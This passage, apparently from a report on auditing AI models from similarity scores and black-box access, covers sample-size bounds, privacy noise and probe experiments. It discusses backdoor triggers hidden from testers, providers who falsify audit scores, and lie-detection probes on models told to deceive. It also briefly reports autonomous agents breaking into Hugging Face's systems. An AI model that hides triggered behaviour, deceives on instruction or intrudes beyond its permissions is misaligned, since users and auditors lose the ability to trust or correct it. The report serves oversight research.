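Each ℓ is one way in which the models can differ, φ_ℓ is how much these two differ in that way, and α_ℓ(q) is how strongly the question brings it out. Let ρ_ℓ be the share of possible questions for which α_ℓ is zero. The chance that m random questions all miss difference ℓ is then ρ_ℓ multiplied by itself m times. The researchers prove that the chance that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is at most

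Σ ρ_ℓ^m + (a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows).

The first part falls exponentially with the number of questions. If the models differ in one way and 70% of questions don't reveal it, the chance of missing it is 2.8% with 10 questions and 0.08% with 20. If there are five such differences and the classifier needs them all, the bound is 14% with 10 questions and 0.4% with 20.

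Asking more questions can't make up for having too few labelled models. In one simulation, the label depended on ten yes-or-no differences at once, which gave 1,024 possible types of model, but there were only 100 labelled examples. The classifier stayed near chance no matter how many questions the researchers used.

They then tried three auditing tasks:

| Task | Models | Informative questions |
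|---|---|---|
| Find models fine-tuned on sensitive data | 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half trained partly on politics and government | Politics and government |
| Find a hidden bias in the system prompt | 100 configurations of Mistral Small, half with a sentence telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches | Requests for recommendations |
| Find systems that can read restricted documents | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B, some with access to invented finance or HR files | Finance and HR |

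In each task, the researchers mixed the informative questions with others that they expected to be useless. They estimated each question's α from the differences between the models' answers, without using the questions' subjects. The estimates agreed only weakly with the intended split, at 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, error was lowest for questions with high estimates, higher for a random mixture, and highest for questions with low estimates.

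The effect was largest for restricted documents. With 80 labelled systems, ten questions with high estimates brought the error close to zero, while about twenty with low estimates left it above 10%. Even questions the researchers expected to be useless did better than chance in all three tasks. An auditor who doesn't know which questions matter can therefore start with a varied set and discard the least informative.

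The main obstacle in practice is getting the labelled models. In each task, the researchers built the whole collection from one base model and varied only one kind of thing, such as a sentence in the system prompt. A commercial chatbot's base model, training and instructions would all differ from those of any collection an auditor could build, so the classifier might respond to those differences instead of the property in question. If the provider's base model is open, however, the auditor could reproduce the setup by fine-tuning copies of it with and without the suspect data.

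## What a similarity audit cannot show

Even a perfect similarity matrix covers only the items the auditor submitted and only one layer of the model, and the provider decides which scores to return. Better statistics can't remove these limits.

### Inputs outside the test set

If an embedding model's output changes only for inputs the auditor never submitted, the similarity matrix for the test items stays the same, and so does everything the auditor computes from it. Eigenvectors can still distinguish two models with equal spectra but different content, but similarity scores alone cannot distinguish two models with the same matrix.

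Random sampling limits how common such a difference can be. Suppose a model behaves differently on 1 in 1,000 inputs, perhaps because a particular phrase triggers a hidden behaviour. One random input misses the trigger with probability 0.999, so m independent random inputs all miss it with probability 0.999^m. To see the behaviour at least once with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

0.999^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

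*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an auditor needs m ≥ ln(1/η)/p queries, where p is the share of inputs that trigger the behaviour and η is the accepted chance of missing it. With p = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the auditor needs 2,996 queries. The first trigger input turns up after 1,000 queries on average, but an auditor who stops there has a 37% chance of having seen none.

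An audit's chance of including a trigger depends on how many inputs it tests, not how many scores it collects. If one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, a similarity matrix for 100 items has 4,950 scores but only a 9.5% chance of including at least one trigger. Scoring 3,000 items against 50 anchors takes about 149,000 scores and raises the chance to 95%. A full matrix for the same 3,000 items takes 4.5 million scores and is no more likely to include a trigger.

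Even if the sample includes a trigger input, the auditor may not notice it, because a single item with odd scores looks like any other outlier. If it takes ten such items to recognize a group, the auditor needs about 15,700 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least ten.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 also refers to the auditor's samples, and the rate in use may be much higher. Srivastava gives the examples of a chatbot whose testers rarely use toxic language, although some users use it in almost everything they write, and a self-driving car bought in a snowy region after little testing in snow. Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of test inputs and a share q of inputs in use, and L is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the harm in use from m random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least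 (qL/4)(1 − p)^m. With 100 tests, p = 0.001, q = 0.5 and L = 1, this bound is about 0.11.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. In Srivastava's proof, every input gets a random number between 0 and 1 and is a trigger if its number is below p. An answer about one input gives no information about any other, so m queries find a trigger with probability at most mp, however the auditor picks them. Srivastava also shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that someone with a secret key could set off a hidden behaviour at will while no tester with realistic computing power could find it.

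Real triggers may be easier to find, because an auditor can guess patterns such as snow or toxic language and sample them on purpose. The proofs also assume that the model matches a safe one exactly on all other inputs, but training a hidden behaviour into a real network may leave traces on those inputs too.

Srivastava derives a more hopeful result for evaluators who can read the hidden switch from inside the model. But those evaluators are also allowed to sample inputs from actual use, which the others can't do. With such inputs, even an auditor who sees only outputs would have a good chance of seeing the behaviour directly.

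### Earlier layers

A similarity score normally compares two final embeddings. Suppose the first layer of a CV model holds one number for experience and one for gender, and the next layer computes the embedding from experience alone. Two CVs that differ only in gender then have a cosine of 1, and no probe on the scores can detect gender. A second product built on the first layer, such as a system for targeting adverts, can still use gender.

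Anything an auditor can read from the embedding must also be present in the earlier layers, because the model calculates the embedding from them, although a linear probe may not be enough to read it there. The earlier layers may also contain information that the auditor cannot find in the embedding.

### Encoded properties and used properties

A model can encode a property that has no effect on its decisions. Suppose two CVs differ only in the applicant's gender and have the embeddings (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) and (−0.3, 0.8, 0.52). Their cosine is 0.82, so an auditor who compares CVs with each other will find gender easily. But if the embedding of a job advert is (0, 1, 0), both CVs score 0.8 against it and rank equally. The chest X-ray study found a weaker form of this. Race could be read from every model, but the gaps in accuracy between racial groups were mostly small.

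Here the auditor can settle the question by scoring both CVs against many real adverts, as long as the service bases its decision on the similarity score. If the service feeds its embeddings to another model, the auditor has to test that model's decisions.

A property can also strongly influence a model's decisions while barely affecting similarity scores. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks that had to answer two yes-or-no questions from the same last hidden layer. Both answers mattered in the same way to the task, but the answer to the easier question explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the answer to the harder one explained only about 5%.

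Suppose the easier feature accounts for 50% of the squared length of every embedding and the harder one for 5%. Two items that differ only in the easier feature have a cosine of 0, while two that differ only in the harder one have a cosine of 0.9. A readout can compensate by giving the harder feature's direction about 3.2 times as much weight. If a feature accounted for only 0.01% of the squared length, items that differed only in that feature would have a cosine of 0.9998. A service that rounds to two decimals would report 1.00, even if a later stage of the system multiplied that feature by a hundred and based its decision on it.

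The same bias complicates comparisons between models. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that two models can compute the same function and still have different similarity structures, if one favours easy features more than the other. In *Representation biases*, representational similarity analysis of networks trained on different combinations of features gave scores that did not reliably follow how much the networks' tasks overlapped. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models behave differently.

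### Scores that the provider controls

The auditor sees only the scores the provider returns and cannot confirm that they were computed from the submitted inputs. Suppose a provider wants to show that its model ignores first names, and the auditor submits two CVs that differ only in the name, Emma or Jack. The provider can replace Emma with Jack before computing the scores. The two CVs then score 1 against each other and have identical rows in the matrix. Every score is a true cosine of real embeddings, so the matrix passes all the checks and supports the provider's claim, whether or not the model ignores names.

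The checks catch careless interference, such as altering individual scores, but they can't detect when a provider consistently answers with another model or removes the gender direction from the embeddings only for the auditor's account.

An auditor can make it harder for the provider to treat audit queries differently by also submitting test items through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with realistic traffic, and comparing the scores with those from the official audit account. If the scores differ by more than noise, the provider should explain why. Matching scores are weaker evidence of equal treatment, since the provider may recognize the test items themselves.

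### Privacy noise

A provider may also have a good reason to alter its scores. As the first section explained, scores can reveal whether a record is in a collection, and Razeghi and Rahimi propose a method called ScoreShield to prevent this. It aims for differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the provider publishes. Replacing one record can multiply the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

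To release the similarity matrix of n records, a provider:

1. Adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry and averages the result with its transpose, so that the matrix is symmetric.
2. Makes one copy in which every negative eigenvalue becomes 0.
3. Makes a second copy in which the diagonal becomes 1 and the other entries stay between −1 and 1.
4. Averages the two copies and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the matrix stops changing.
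5. Removes any negative eigenvalues that remain and rescales the diagonal to 1.

Steps 2 to 5 can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only the noisy matrix.

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the matrix. Replacing a record alters 2(n − 1) entries, each by at most 2, so the square root of the summed squared changes is at most 2√(2(n − 1)), or about 28 for 100 records. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 14, on scores that run from −1 to 1.

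Without the later steps, the total squared error grows as n³, because there are n² entries and the noise variance in each is proportional to n. Razeghi and Rahimi prove that projecting the noisy matrix onto the nearest valid cosine matrix reduces this growth to at most n², so the average error per score no longer grows with the number of records.

That improvement is less impressive than it sounds. A provider that ignored its data and published 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else would also have a total squared error of at most n², since no squared cosine exceeds 1. The bound guarantees useful scores only when the factor multiplying n², which is proportional to √(ln(2/δ))/ε, is small, and that requires weak privacy. If the embeddings span only r dimensions, a sharper bound applies under some conditions and limits the average squared error per score to an amount proportional to r instead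 of n. Both bounds are for the exact nearest matrix, but the faster steps above return a valid matrix that may not be the nearest one.

### What the clustering tests mean for an auditor

Razeghi and Rahimi tested whether groups can still be detected after this treatment. They drew 64 random photographs at a time from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and computed cosines from an image model's embeddings. They gave only the released matrix to a clustering algorithm and measured how well its groups matched the classes. They repeated the test with 64 and 100 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. As ε rose, the results from the released matrix approached those from the true one. At very small ε the noise dominated, and the later steps could not in general recover the original order of the scores.

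Auditors have reason to be cautious about these results. First, the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to look for, while an auditor of an unknown model would have to work out that number from the eigenvalues. Second, they set the noise in their main results as though one record could change the matrix by at most 2. For 64 records the true maximum is about 22, so fully protecting every record would take about 11 times as much noise.

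Even under that lighter setting, δ = 10^(−8) and ε = 10 give the noise in each score a standard deviation of about 0.87 after step 1. For 64 items, a group's signal must then exceed 7 to produce a separate eigenvalue, according to the noise-edge formulas. A group's signal is at most its size, so ten classes of about six photographs each can't reach that threshold. With ε = 100 the threshold falls to 0.7 and the classes would be visible. But the formal privacy guarantee would be almost meaningless, because e^100 is about 10^43.

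As before, the noise edge doesn't limit an auditor who already has labels. With 100 CVs, 50 from women and 50 from men, there are 2,450 pairs of the same gender and 2,500 of different genders. At ε = 10, with the same lighter setting, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of about 0.025. A true difference of 0.1 would be easy to detect, at least before the later steps, which may shift both averages. Testing for a named property therefore works under much more privacy noise than discovering unnamed groups does.

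The noise also matters when a service protects one row of scores at a time, because an audit could easily mistake privacy noise for a weak model. In Razeghi and Rahimi's face-recognition tests, one model judged whether two photographs showed the same person with 99.7% accuracy without noise. Accuracy fell to 92.1% at ε = 100 and 61.7% at ε = 20, with δ = 0.0001 and guessing at 50%. On a harder benchmark, the strictest threshold allowed only one false match per million comparisons between different people. At that threshold, the model accepted 89.5% of true matches without noise and 73.2% at ε = 100. At ε = 35, no threshold kept false matches that rare.

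Auditors normally reduce noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers, but an attacker would defeat the privacy protection the same way. The privacy guarantee covers a single release, and losses add up over repeated queries. A provider that takes privacy seriously will therefore limit repeats or return the same noisy answer each time, and either measure prevents the auditor from averaging the noise away.

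This conflict is easier to manage if the provider publishes ε, δ and the noise level. The privacy guarantee assumes that attackers know the method and its parameters, so publishing them doesn't weaken it, and the auditor can use them to calculate which effects the audit could have missed. The provider could also give an auditor the exact scores under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the noisy matrix, but then the people in the collection have to trust the auditor.

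### How much access, data and compute are worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how much each of these resources helps an auditor. For each of three tasks, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's access to the target model, its number of queries and its number of parameters. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or token probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

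| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Target models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
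| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUC | AUC |

The researchers ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data with five input features, one of which marked the group. They rewarded a gap between the groups in some classifiers and penalized it in others, to get a wide range of gaps. The probe estimated the gap from a set of inputs and the model's responses to them. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

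The gap between two groups is the difference between the model's average outputs for each. If an auditor compares 50 yes-or-no predictions from each group, and about half are positive, the standard error of the gap is 0.1. Four times as many queries would halve that error, while seeing inside the model would add little information about the averages.

**Manipulated answers.** For each input, the dishonest developer ran the model on a nearby input that got the opposite prediction, and reported that result. An early version of the experiment used the nearest such inputs, but they were so close to the model's decision boundary that the raw score identified them almost perfectly. In the final version, the developer instead picked a substitute that the model classified with similar confidence.

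A probe that saw only the predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input carries information about the true input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes seldom helped.

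**Lies.** A user asked a language model whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the AUC by 0.13 on average. Each layer further in added 0.01 or less.

Extra transcripts helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUC by at most 0.035. The results differed widely between models. From the reply text alone, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. For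 Mistral, access to layers further in kept helping, and more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject or choosing a wrong answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-answer lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, on average, whenever they could see hidden layers, perhaps because they learned details specific to the first kind. A high AUC in one setting is therefore weak evidence that an auditor has found a general lie detector.

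The first two tasks used small classifiers and synthetic data, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial systems. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

None of the three tasks tested score access. The fairness probe used distances between queries, but the researchers computed them from inputs and activations that the probe's designer already had. In the lie-detection task, when the researchers added the hidden layer nearest the output to the text and token probabilities, an ordinary logistic regression reached an AUC of at least 0.97 on all four models with 3,000 transcripts. Like ridge regression, this method needs only inner products between the training examples and the new one. If a provider returned accurate inner products of that layer's hidden vectors, an auditor might therefore detect these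 lies almost as well as with the vectors themselves, but the study did not test this.

### Whether black-box access is enough

An audit from similarity scores is a special case of a black-box audit, in which the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that access to a model's internals allows methods such as stronger adversarial attacks, interpretability research and fine-tuning, which are hard or impossible from the outside.

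The experiment on manipulated answers supports Goyal and colleagues, because no number of queries made up for seeing only the predictions. They also cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But in another comparison they cite, deception detectors that used internal activations were only slightly better than black-box ones.

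In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, which documents about how a company built it may not. They also argue that the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the system responds to the auditor as it would to any other user and the auditor's inputs resemble those in real use. Srivastava's hidden triggers and a dishonest provider would violate these conditions. Cen and Alur leave open when an audit needs more than the minimum.

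Companies object to giving auditors deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. The concern is reasonable, but such information can leak even without internal access. Outsiders have recovered the hidden widths of commercial language models from token probabilities, and face embeddings from similarity scores. Goyal and colleagues add that people have used API access to extract training data and to train rival models on the outputs. Companies already accept some of this risk from paying customers, so the question is how much more risk an auditor's access would add.

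If a company won't give an auditor access to its model's hidden layers, the auditor can ask for more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues see this as room for negotiation. In their results, an auditor measuring a fairness gap loses little by accepting more queries. For lie detection, 30 times as many transcripts still worked slightly less well on average than access to one hidden layer. For detecting manipulated answers, more queries or computing power did not substitute for hidden layers when the auditor saw only predictions.

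A provider could give the auditor similarity scores from several hidden layers as well as the output. The auditor could then test properties that the final embedding has lost, without receiving the weights or the orientation of the hidden vectors. A dishonest provider could still falsify the scores.

Evaluators who work inside a company can have deep access but may lose independence. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Outside auditors with only scores can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but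 they can't directly confirm that the scores came from the model that customers use.
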